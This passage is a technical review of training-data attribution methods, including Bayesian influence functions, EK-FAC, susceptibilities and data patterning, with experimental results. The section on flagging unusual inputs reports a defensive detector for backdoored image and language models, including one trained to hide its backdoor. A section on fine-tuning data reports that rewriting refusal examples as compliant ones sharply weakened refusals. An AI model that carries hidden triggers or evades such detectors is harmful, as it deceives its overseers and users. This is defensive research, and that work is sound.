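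A network that fits every training example exactly meets that condition, because each squared error is then zero at every global minimum. But each example's gradient is also zero there, so the predicted shift is zero. For example, a model with parameters $a$ and $b$ and two training examples with losses $\tfrac12(a+b-5)^2$ and $\tfrac12(a-b-1)^2$ has its only minimum at $a=3$, $b=2$. The minimum stays there for any positive weight on the second example, but if that example is removed completely, gradient descent from zero ends at $a=b=2.5$. The slope is correct but doesn't predict the jump when the weight reaches zero. Real classifiers seldom reach a loss of exactly zero, so their influences are rarely all zero, but one that has memorised the mislabelled van comes close to this case.

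The condition fails when removing the example breaks a tie between solutions. Suppose a loss has two global minima with the same total and the same shape, and the van image has a loss of 0.1 at one and 0.3 at the other. The posterior gives each minimum a probability of one half. Without the image, the minimum where its loss was 0.3 becomes the better one, and its probability rises to 0.550 at $\beta=1$ and to practically 1 at $\beta=100$. Shifting each draw slightly can't reproduce this change, because probability moves from one minimum to the other while the minima may not move.

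The covariance formula handles the milder case well. At $\beta=1$ the covariance between being at the worse-fitting minimum and the loss on the image is $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, so the formula predicts a probability of 0.55. But that calculation needs draws from both minima, and a localised posterior has draws from only one, so it misses the change, as the classical formula does.

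## Testing the predictions against retraining

Experiments are needed to show how often such failures matter. The direct test is to predict the effect of a change in the data, train new networks on the changed data, and compare the results with the prediction. Removing examples one at a time takes too many runs, because the effects are small compared with the noise of training. Most tests therefore remove large random subsets, which have bigger effects, and summarise the results in a linear datamodelling score.

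### The linear datamodelling score

Park and colleagues introduced the score in 2023 along with TRAK, an attribution method. Take one test question with observable $\phi$, such as the loss on the van photograph, and let $\tau_i$ be the influence that some method assigns to training example $i$. For a random subset $S$ of the training data, the method predicts

$$\hat\phi(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\tau_i ,$$

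up to a constant. Training a new network on $S$ gives the actual value. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual values across many subsets, averaged over many test questions. It is 1 if the predicted order is always right, and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes.

Suppose four training examples, A to D, have influences of −0.4, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 on the test loss, and someone trains a network on each pair.

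| Training subset | Sum of influences | Test loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.50 | 0.6 |
| A and C | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| A and D | −0.20 | 0.9 |
| B and C | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| B and D | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| C and D | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The two orders differ by only two swaps of neighbours, so the score is 0.89. Multiplying every influence by a thousand would not change the score. A good score therefore shows that a method can rank subsets by how good they are for a test question, but not that it can predict how much better one is than another.

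The score also doesn't measure everything people want from attribution. Each sum covers thousands of examples, so errors on individual examples can cancel. A method that gave every truck photograph the same influence could still score above zero, because random subsets contain different numbers of trucks, but it wouldn't help with the mislabelled van. Random subsets also resemble one another. If 500 of the 50,000 photographs were taken at night, a random half contains 250 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the test never includes a training set without any. Because the score compares predicted and actual losses, it can't detect a removal that changes only how much retrained networks differ from one another.

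Kreer and colleagues print a different formula, which ranks the test questions within each subset and then averages over the subsets. Some test questions are hard for every network, so a method could score well just by identifying those, even if it couldn't tell one subset from another. The printed formula may only be a mistake, but if the experiments used it, their scores are weaker evidence that a method predicts the effect of changing the data than the usual score would be.

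### EK-FAC

The main alternative to the Bayesian influence function in these tests is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), the structured approximation of the Hessian that Grosse and colleagues used for large language models.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores any curvature that links weights in different layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $\delta a^\top$, and the layer's part of the curvature matrix is an average over products of entries of $a$ and entries of $\delta$. The approximation averages the two separately:

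$$H_W \approx A\otimes S, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $S$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each. Computing the inverse also takes little compute, because it equals $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$.

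Averaging inputs and gradients separately is correct only if they vary independently, which they generally don't. The eigenvalue correction removes part of the resulting error by keeping the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ and replacing each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along that eigenvector. Kreer and colleagues point out that the remaining errors don't shrink with more data. An accurate sampler, by contrast, would estimate its covariances more precisely the longer it ran.

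The comparison also included two simpler methods. Gradient similarity omits the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training and test gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, then applies an approximate curvature correction to them. TRAK works best when averaged over several trained networks, but this comparison used only one.

### Retraining an image classifier

The CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-9, a convolutional network with about two million weights. Kreer and colleagues set aside 2,500 images for a warm-up phase and used the other 47,500 for training and attribution. They computed the influence of some or all of these 47,500 images on the losses of 10,000 test images. Then they trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets, each containing 10 to 70 percent of the images under study, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

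The Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC scored about the same, and both consistently beat gradient similarity and TRAK. EK-FAC did slightly better on the larger sets of images, within the margin of error, and the Bayesian method did slightly better on the smaller ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster. Kreer and colleagues, who presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, claim "state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining experiments" in their abstract. That is fair if EK-FAC is the state of the art. However, they left out of the comparison ASTRA, a 2025 method described in their paper that refines the EK-FAC solution with hundreds of further updates per test question.

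Some agreement was expected, since the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is a damped version of the classical one. But EK-FAC used damping of $10^{-8}$, while the sampler settings imply damping of 50 relative to the average loss. With damping that strong, the classical formula is close to gradient similarity except in the steepest directions, yet the Bayesian method beat gradient similarity. Curvature in those directions may explain this, as may departures from a quadratic loss or the preconditioning in the sampler. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the method's sensitivity to higher-order structure in the loss might explain its small-data advantage, but they can't rule out errors in EK-FAC or some more mundane difference.

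The retrained networks were also very different from the network under study because they trained for only one epoch (pass through the data) instead of eight. With the listed batch size of 1,024, eight epochs take about 370 steps, while one epoch on 70 percent of the 47,500 images takes 33. In the smallest setting the paper lists, the subset is a tenth of a tenth of the data, or 475 images, which fit in a single batch. That test is probably closer to predicting the effect of one training step than the result of full retraining. Nguyen and colleagues had found single steps much easier for gradient-based methods to predict. The small-data advantage therefore shouldn't count for much until someone reproduces it with fully trained networks.

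Scores also varied substantially between seeds, although those for the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the linear datamodelling score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the real effect of removing training examples. Noise between training runs would favour the first explanation. With one network per subset and noise as large as the true differences between subsets, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Training several networks on each subset would help to decide, because the scores should rise and vary less between seeds if noise was the main problem, but stay low if the predictions were.

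### Fine-tuning a language model

The method did worse in the Pythia-14M test. Kreer and colleagues took a checkpoint from the model's original training and fine-tuned it on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They then fine-tuned 100 more copies, each on a random half of those sequences, and predicted the loss on 256 other sequences.

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Standard deviation |
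|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

All three scores are low, even though the Bayesian one comes from the best settings found. The standard deviations are large compared with the gaps between the scores. The correlations behind each average all depend on the same 100 models, so the uncertainty in each average is larger than the standard error of about 0.01 that 100 independent correlations would give. If the standard error were that small, the Bayesian method would be clearly behind.

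Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling, and the comparison with gradient similarity gives this some support. The implied damping at these settings is 62.5, so if most of the curvature is well below that, the exact covariance should rank examples roughly as gradient similarity does. The sampled estimate scored half as high as gradient similarity, which suggests that sampling lost information. Run length is unlikely to be the whole problem, since the CIFAR-10 run worked with a third as many draws.

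Another possible explanation is that the sampler varied only the attention weights, while fine-tuning changed every weight in the model, so the sampler missed any influence through the others. To separate the two explanations, one could calculate the classical formula directly with the same damping, once for the attention weights alone and once for all the weights. If the attention-only version also scored about 0.11, the restriction to attention weights would be the cause, and if it scored near 0.2, the sampler would be. One could also run the sampler again and let every weight vary.

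The test was also short. Half of the sequences make eight batches of 256, so each copy took eight steps from the same starting weights. Influence estimates ought to do best with warm starts and short runs. Lee and colleagues had predicted the outcome of 100 steps of continued training well by differentiating through those steps. They used other models and removed other data, so the results aren't directly comparable, but their success makes it unlikely that eight steps of fine-tuning are inherently unpredictable.

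### Cost in larger models

The best argument for sampling is that it takes less time and storage on large models. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 prompts with completions, using Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. For the largest models, the Bayesian sampling method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of graphics memory. EK-FAC also had to store 41 GiB of fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-weight model.

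This advantage depends heavily on the job. EK-FAC first has to fit its curvature matrices, for which the experiment used a million documents, and then compares gradients for each pair of a training sequence and a test question. The sampler has nothing to fit, but at every draw it must compute the loss on every training sequence and every test question. With 2,000 draws and 418 sequences, that takes 836,000 evaluations of the model, which is of the same order as the million documents in the fit. Most of the hundredfold difference therefore presumably comes from other sources, such as decomposing large matrices and using memory-saving options that moved part of EK-FAC's work to slower processors.

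The comparison shifts in EK-FAC's favor if the question is which of a million training sequences influenced those 18 answers. With 2,000 draws, the sampler would need two billion evaluations. EK-FAC would need at most 18 million gradient comparisons after the fit, and it could reuse the fit for later questions. According to the paper, EK-FAC is better when there are many questions or sequences. The paper recommends the Bayesian method for a few questions, or for influences between individual tokens, since the recorded losses give the influence between every pair of tokens at once. Some other methods cover whole training corpora by storing compressed gradients. One of them, TrackStar, needs up to 87 terabytes of storage for a large web dataset.

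The speed comparison did not include retraining, which would have taken too much compute. The results themselves also give little evidence of accuracy. For a question to Pythia-2.8B about its objective function, neither method picked out training sequences that a person would recognise as relevant, and much of the Bayesian influence came from shared tokens such as full stops and the word "for". Influences between single tokens made more sense, linking "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

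In an image model trained on ImageNet, the two methods disagreed about the sign of some influences. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method counted pictures of oranges as helpful, and EK-FAC counted them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, because oranges help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. This is a plausible account of what the network has learned, but if someone retrained it without the oranges, its average loss on the lemon would move in only one direction, so at most one of the methods can have predicted that direction correctly.

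### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested influence estimates on larger language models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026). They changed the fine-tuning data and measured the effect on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They first fine-tuned four models of between one and seven billion weights on 64,000 examples of instructions and responses, then used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on the probability of 300 model abstentions. They took the top and bottom 1,600 examples (2.5 percent of the data each) and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses while keeping the instructions. Then they retrained from the same base model with the same data order and compared the results with those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

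Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples, but in retraining these effects were weak, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and didn't grow consistently with the number of examples or the size of the weight. Rewriting responses as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

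| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most supportive examples rewritten | Most opposed examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Refusal of harmful requests followed the same pattern. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 after training on the original data. Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to support refusal should have raised the score, but it fell to 0.816. Replacing the responses in those examples with compliant ones lowered it to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631.

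So the ranking found examples that matter, but it didn't predict the effect of deleting them. This may be partly because EK-FAC estimated changes in the probability of particular abstention sentences, while the experiments counted the responses that another language model judged to be abstentions. A deletion could have changed those probabilities as predicted without changing the count.

Luo and colleagues used the Bayesian influence function only after retraining the models. At each of several checkpoints, they sampled nearby weights and calculated how strongly the loss on each selected example correlated with the loss on the 300 abstentions. They did this with each example's original response and again with its rewritten one. The correlations were consistently higher with the rewritten responses. This fits the behaviour of the retrained models, but it is a weak test. The rewritten responses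 and the abstentions are both short statements of being unable to answer, so their losses would probably be correlated even under a poor approximation of the posterior.

The same samples could have supported a real prediction. Rewriting an example amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, so with $\phi$ as the loss on the target answers, the first-order change in its average is

$$\beta\big(\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_{\text{old}})-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_{\text{new}})\big).$$

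Summing this over the 1,600 examples would predict how far the target loss should fall, and comparing that with the same sum for the random sets would predict the advantage of the selected examples. Correlations can't provide these predictions because they discard the size of the covariances. The retrained models already exist, so the comparison would require little extra work beyond the sampling.

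Rosser and Lee reported similar trouble with deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on about 25,000 documents, scored the documents for seven behaviours by several methods including EK-FAC, and retrained without the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent. For most behaviours this worked no better than removing documents at random, though refusal was the clear exception. They suspect that most of the other behaviours came from earlier training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, even a perfect attribution method would find few documents to remove.

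They also ran a control in which they knew which data caused the behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the model trained on this mixture gave them 18.7 percent of the time. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove.

| Documents removed by | Share that were financial advice | Harmful answers after retraining |
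|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the documents | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method, but the model retrained after EK-FAC's filtering gave harmful answers at twice the rate. Perhaps some of the advice mattered more than the rest, or the retrained models differed by chance. A language model that simply read the documents did far better. Rosser and Lee didn't include the Bayesian influence function, and a method should at least beat the language model in this control before anyone relies on it to filter data. Their broader results are less settled. Stripping the bold formatting from training documents didn't make their model use less bold, but someone who tried a quick replication found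 that it did with the right documents, and cautioned that the replication might be wrong.

### Flagging unusual inputs

The strongest results for the sampled distribution come from a task that involves no retraining. In April 2026, Keenan and colleagues reported tests of their backdoor detector, which flags an input if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted inputs across the sampled weights. The new input has no label, so they measure its loss against the network's own prediction.

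The tests used image classifiers compromised by seven kinds of attack, across four datasets, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a defence blocks the attack without losing accuracy on normal images. The best version of the method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. These figures assume the best possible threshold for separating normal from suspicious inputs, but in practice users would have to guess that threshold.

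The results for language models were even stronger. Keenan and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one; guessing would give 0.5. For a version of Gemma 2 with two billion weights that misbehaved whenever the user's biography described a software engineer, the probability was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best method based on internal activations. When the attacker had also trained the model to hide the backdoor from such methods, it was 1.000, compared with 0.910. For a simple trigger in a Llama model with eight billion weights, it was at least 0.987.

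These results are good evidence that the sampled losses contain information about which inputs depend on the same parts of a network, and that sampling can work in language models much larger than Pythia-14M. But detection is easier than attribution, because it only has to separate two groups of inputs and can succeed even if the size of every covariance is wrong. It also doesn't test what the network would have become with other data. Backdoored classifiers would also be convenient for testing this, because the poisoned training images are known. One could use the original samples to predict how removing some of the poisoned images would change the loss on triggered images, then retrain without them.

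## Predicting and choosing changes to whole kinds of data

Questions about training data are often about whole kinds of data. For example, a developer may want to know how adding more computer code would change a language model, or how removing the photographs taken at night would change a classifier. One way to answer is to add up the influences of single examples. Another is to treat the change as a shift in the distribution the data come from.

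Let $q$ be the original distribution and $q'$ the distribution of one kind of data, such as code. The mixture

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

replaces a fraction $h$ of the original data with code. The fraction can also be negative. If 1 percent of the photographs show night scenes and $q'$ is the distribution of night photographs, then $h = 0.01$ raises their share to 1.99 percent and $h = -0.0101$ removes them.

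The average loss under the mixture is $L^h = (1-h)L + hL'$, where $L'$ is the average loss on $q'$, so its derivative with respect to $h$ is $L' - L$. The susceptibility of an observable $\phi$ is the derivative of its posterior average, divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\; L'-L).$$

The covariance appears for the same reason as it did for one example's weight.

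If $q'$ contains just one example $z$, the formula becomes $\chi_z = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_z - L)$. This is the example's Bayesian influence (without the factor $\beta$) plus a constant that is the same for every example. Since $L'$ is the average of $\ell_z$ over $q'$ and covariance is linear, the susceptibility for any kind of data is the average of $\chi_z$ over examples of that kind. Once a sampler has recorded the losses on enough text, a researcher can therefore group the examples as code, legal documents or anything else without sampling again.

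A mixture keeps the total amount of data fixed, whereas a deletion reduces it. In the earlier model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the posterior mean is 3, and moving the mixture towards the 6 changes it to exactly $3+3h$. Setting $h=-1/3$ removes the 6 and gives the other numbers more weight. The susceptibility of $w$ is 0.75, which multiplied by $n\beta=4$ gives the slope of 3, so the linear prediction of 2 is exact, whereas the deletion formula predicted 2.25. The linear prediction still fails for the posterior average of $(w-3)^2$, which rises from 0.25 to 1.25 even though its susceptibility is zero, because fixing the amount of data removes only one source of curvature.

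### Responses of one part of a network

So far the observable has usually been the loss on a test question. Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities to study the internal parts of neural networks, and chose observables suited to that purpose. For a component $C$, such as one attention head, the observable is the rise in average loss, $L(w)-L(w^*)$, when only the weights in $C$ vary. Multiplying its average by $n\beta$ gives the estimate of the local learning coefficient restricted to $C$. The susceptibility then describes how much more or less tightly the loss would constrain $C$ if the data shifted.

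The sign of a susceptibility can also be interpreted. Suppose a head helps to predict the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Changes to its weights that raise the loss on that word will tend to raise the overall loss, which makes the covariance positive and the susceptibility negative. Baker and colleagues call this expression. If changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the word more probable, the susceptibility is positive, and they call this suppression. They compare values only after subtracting each head's average, which removes the constant term. Other researchers classify neurons as promoting or suppressing a word from their direct effect on the output, and a preliminary comparison found no simple relation between the two classifications. The labels are therefore best read as descriptions of a covariance until someone has checked what a particular head does.

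### What the response matrix describes

The response matrix is a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data or each single token in its context. Baker and colleagues computed one for a language model with three million weights, two layers and eight attention heads per layer, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads along which the responses vary most.

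One direction accounted for 95.3 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 percent in the second, while the next accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent. Yet the second direction was the informative one for the network as a whole. It linked repeated word pairs in the text to the induction circuit, a group of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Earlier work had identified these heads by other means. The susceptibilities had very little correlation with the tokens' losses, or with the change in loss when a head is switched off, so they weren't simply another way to measure either quantity.

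In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) increased the number of patterns found from a few broad ones to hundreds. They computed the responses of the attention heads in Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens from 13 sections of the Pile, linked each token to those with similar responses, and searched the resulting graph for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to the rest. They found 510 interpretable clusters. One contains the 2 in squared variables, another the opening brackets of mathematical functions, and another contractions such as "'m" and "'ve".

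They explain the clusters by patterns in the data. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, raising the weight of either one should have a similar effect on the model. They decompose the conditional distribution of the next token into modes, and show that each token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to those modes, minus a constant. The coefficients in this sum depend only on the data, and the responses depend only on the model. Nobody can compute the modes of real text exactly, so the link from a given cluster to a given mode remains a hypothesis.

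Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. These autoencoders were for a different model, Pythia-70M, so the match is good evidence that both methods find real patterns in text, but weaker evidence about the mechanism inside the 14-million-weight model. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

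These findings describe networks after training. A head that responds strongly to code when its weights change slightly did not necessarily form because of code, and might have formed on a different dataset too. Finding out requires changing the data and retraining.

### Running the matrix backwards

The same matrix can also help us choose which data to change. Let $d\mu$ be the change in the observables' averages and $dh$ the change in the mixture. If we leave out the factor $n\beta$, the linear prediction is $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose the $d\mu$ they want, solve for $dh$, adjust the training data accordingly and retrain. They call this patterning.

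Suppose the observables are the average losses for two heads, and the entries below give the change in each loss, in thousandths of a unit, when the share of one kind of data rises by one percentage point.

| | More code | More legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | 1 | 3 |

We want to raise A's value by 1 and leave B's alone. Adding 0.25 points of code would raise A by 1, but it would also raise B by 0.25. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in code and legal text, the requirements are $4a+2b=1$ and $a+3b=0$. The solution is $a=0.3$ and $b=-0.1$, so we add 0.3 points of code instead of 0.25 and remove 0.1 points of legal text to cancel the code's effect on B.

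The inversion works much less well when two kinds of data have similar effects. If B's row were 3.8 and 2 instead, the same target would require $a=5$ and $b=-9.5$. Small errors in the matrix would also matter more. If the true entry were 3.9 instead of 3.8, B would rise by 0.5, half the intended change in A, whereas the same error in the corresponding entry of the first table would move B by only 0.03.

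Real response matrices are closer to the second case, because one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. For the small language model, Wang and Murfet report that the first direction accounts for 95.75 percent of the variance, the second for 2.24 percent and the fifth for 0.24 percent. The strength of a response is proportional to the square root of its direction's share, so producing a given change along the second direction requires altering the data about 6.5 times as much as along the first. The fifth direction requires about 20 times as much, and the linear prediction may not hold for an alteration that large.

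With thousands of training examples and only a few observables, many reweightings satisfy the equations. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares, $dh = \chi^\dagger d\mu$. *Patterning in Practice* notes that even if the estimate of $\chi$ converges to the right matrix, its pseudo-inverse need not converge to the pseudo-inverse of that matrix. Adding a small constant before inverting, much like damping, would fix this, but the paper's experiments used the plain pseudo-inverse.

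In four experiments, researchers retrained networks after examining susceptibilities. All four tested whether a change in the data moved the outcome in the expected direction. None compared the predicted size of the effect with the measured size, a comparison that the linear datamodelling score at least attempts by ranking.

### Promoting and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-weight language model. Their target was the second principal direction, and for such a target the formula reweights the data along the matching pattern of tokens. They scored the training tokens and gave those with strongly negative scores, mostly repeated pairs, a loss weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. They left tokens with positive scores at their normal weight, though the exact formula would have changed those too.

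They trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibilities to repeated pairs were about a tenth as large as in the baseline. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier. Baseline models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. The baseline models had the lowest loss on the original data, and the models with a weight of 0 had the highest, as expected after removing a common pattern from training.

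The prediction was correct, but it was easy to make. If a circuit predicts repeated pairs, a model that isn't rewarded for predicting them is unlikely to develop it. A simple text search could also have selected repeated pairs, and the experiment doesn't compare that rule with the susceptibility scores. Nor did the method save computation, since Wang and Murfet estimate that scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much as training the model once. They expect the ratio to improve for large models, because the computation needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size, while the computation for a fixed number of susceptibilities grows in proportion to size. They also suggest training a second network to predict the scores.

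Two smaller experiments in the same paper changed the data by hand. In one, collapsing long runs of spaces disrupted the arrangement of spacing tokens in a plot of the susceptibilities. In the other, replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets created a similar arrangement for brackets. Both show that susceptibilities respond to the training data, as patterning requires, but the researchers chose these changes by looking at plots rather than by inverting a matrix.

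### Choosing between two algorithms

Their other main experiment is a better test, because the right data are harder to guess. Small transformers learn to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training set leaves out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore label every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, since a model that counts wrongly accepts them all.

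Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect that changing the data can change which of two solutions the posterior favours. If both have the same loss, the posterior gives more probability to the simpler one, meaning the one with the lower local learning coefficient $\lambda$, by a factor of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ at $\beta=1$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in $\lambda$. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 makes the simpler solution about 450 times as probable. A change to the data that raises one solution's coefficient should therefore shift the posterior towards the other. Applying this to trained networks assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

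The response matrix has two rows, one for the nesting solution and one for the counting solution. If the rows are orthogonal and equally long, the pseudo-inverse changes each example's weight in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training sequences in 30 models and compared the three models that nested best with the three that counted most consistently. The sequences with the largest differences fell into recognisable types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and should make the nesting solution more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and their closing parentheses tend to come too early. They should make the counting solution more complex.

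They generated more sequences of each type, replaced ordinary incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 models on each resulting dataset. Accuracy on the omitted sequences is near 1 for a model that checks nesting and near 0 for one that counts.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

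Both shifts went in the intended direction, and the first left no nesting models. The two altered datasets also serve as controls for each other, because a general effect of adding unusual sequences would be unlikely to move the results in opposite directions. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so none of them directly indicated which rule was wanted.

The explanation behind the prediction was only partly right. When Wang and Murfet measured $\lambda$ in 15 models, the "almost nested" data raised it for nesting models and barely changed it for counting ones, as planned. The "almost equal" data were supposed to raise it for counting models, but lowered it everywhere, and most for nesting models. The gap still moved in favour of nesting, so the retraining gave the predicted result for an unplanned reason. They suggest the change was too big for a linear approximation, which seems likely,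 because only about 500 in 100,000 random sequences are "almost nested", while the altered dataset contained 36,600 of them among its 100,000 incorrect sequences.

Getting from the matrix to the new data also took a good deal of human judgment. The researchers looked at the extreme sequences, described what they had in common and wrote programs to generate more. For the "almost equal" type, they passed over the correctly nested sequences, which were slightly more extreme, because they couldn't interpret them. So the experiment shows that susceptibilities can help a researcher choose which data to add, but it doesn't test the exact reweighting that the formula gives.

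### Data from physical systems

Hitchcock and colleagues use a parameter that the data already have. Their first system is a 16 × 16 grid in which each site is occupied with probability $h$, keeping only grids where occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top (physicists call this percolation). A transformer with 15 million weights learns to predict the sites one by one, on grids with $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6. If $K$ is the number of occupied sites in a grid, the susceptibility is, up to an error of order $1/n$,

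$$\chi(h) = -\frac{1}{h(1-h)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\phi,\; \mathrm{Cov}_x(K,\ell)\big).$$

The inner covariance is taken over grids $x$ and measures whether a network with weights $w$ does worse on denser grids. The outer covariance is taken over sampled weights, as before. The observable $\phi$ is the average loss on grids of density $h$.

The total susceptibility mostly reflected how well the model was calibrated. It was negative at densities below the middle of the range, positive above it, and shrank towards zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues then kept only the losses at critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible given the sites already seen. This part was positive at every density and largest at low ones. They concluded that the model would learn most about forming a path from sparse grids.

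To test this, they retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids. They gave each model half of a grid, let it fill in the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Models trained mostly on sparse grids learned more quickly to make tall clusters, and models trained mostly on dense grids learned more slowly. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't quantify the difference.

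This is a real prediction about training, though again perhaps not a surprising one. A path seldom forms by chance in a sparse grid, so requiring one is more informative to the model. A much simpler diagnostic, the dot product between the gradient of the loss at one density and the gradient at critical sites, also ordered the densities consistently throughout training. It changed sign twice while the model was learning percolation, so Hitchcock and colleagues find it less clear than the susceptibility. They leave a more detailed comparison and a systematic check of the sampler settings to later work.

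They also show how to create a parameter where the data have none. Take any number $\psi(x)$ that describes an example, and tilt the distribution towards examples in which it is large:

$$q_h(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{h\psi(x)}.$$

At $h=0$ the susceptibility is then minus the covariance of $\phi$ with $\mathrm{Cov}_x(\psi,\ell)$, again up to an error of order $1/n$. For a network that predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles, they chose the total force of the collisions as $\psi$. The susceptibility of the attention heads changed from positive to negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly, while the susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat. They didn't retrain with more or fewer collisions, so the sign change marks when the network learned to predict colliding particles but doesn't show that different data would have made it learn this sooner.

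### Reward models that prefer long answers

The largest test concerns reward models. Developers use these to train chatbots: a reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

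$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. In open datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56 to 63 percent of the time, and reward models amplify this into a strong preference for length. *Patterning in Practice* aims to reduce that preference without collecting new data.

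A benchmark called RM-Bench makes the bias measurable by rewriting good and bad answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. In its Easy comparisons the better answer is also the longer or more richly formatted one. In Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The observables were the average losses on these three groups. The target, $(2,-1,-2)$, asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard. Each of 74,508 training pairs then received the weight

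$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j,$$

where $\hat\chi$ is the estimated response matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The baseline was the same Gemma 2 9B model trained on the unweighted pairs. A second version of the target used 15 observables, splitting each group into five subjects. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, and the figures are percentages of correct judgments, averaged over five training runs.

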